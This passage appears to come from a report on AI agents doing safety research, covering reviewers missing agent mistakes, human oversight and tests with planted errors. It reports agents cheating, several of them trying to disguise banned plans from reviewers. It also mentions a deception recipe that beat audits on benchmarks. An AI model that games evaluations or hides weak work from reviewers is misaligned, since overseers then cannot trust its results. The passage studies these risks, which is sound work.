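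Reviewers may also not think to look for some of the mistakes. For example, an agent might save a test in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. Mistakes do more damage when agents design the measures themselves, because every recipe that a search optimises against a flawed measure inherits the flaw.

There is some evidence that agents will try to get weak work past a reviewer. Chen and colleagues confirmed 39 cases of cheating, and in eight of them the agent tried to disguise a banned plan. None of the eight reached the top three on a leaderboard. This is mildly reassuring, but the count excludes any attempts that went undetected.

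Chen and colleagues argue that their task avoids the problem because an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible person, determines whether a fix works. The benchmark can settle which recipe scores higher, but people still have to judge whether it measures the right thing. The winning deception recipe did far better on its benchmarks than in the audits.

The argument also counts against relying on people, because putting a person in charge of these tasks doesn't make the decisions correct if human judgement on them is flawed. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must learn to do such work reliably, and they consider two approaches. Developers could train agents on similar tasks that are easier to grade and hope that the skill carries over, but they can't confirm that it has unless they can grade the hard task. Or they could split a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can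 check, but then somebody has to recombine answers that depend on one another. The paper is a theoretical argument and doesn't measure how often serious errors get past reviewers today.

For some tasks, developers could measure whether a person is still needed. Bowkis and colleagues propose exercises in which one team hides errors in a body of research and another tries to find them with the help of agents. A developer could do the same with a benchmark by planting 20 wrong answers among 200 items and giving the set to a model and to a person. If the model repeatedly finds 19 and the person finds 12, the developer has little reason to keep the person on that job.

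This kind of test works for labelling and benchmark checking, because the developer knows the right answers. It is much less useful for release decisions, because nobody can plant a failure they haven't thought of. It doesn't work for setting the limit on over-refusal, because there is no right answer to compare with. A company could let a model set that limit anyway, and the model might choose sensibly, but the model would then be deciding how to weigh some people's interests against others'. OpenAI's published principles seem to rule this out, because they commit the company to keeping humanity in control of how AI behaviour is shaped.
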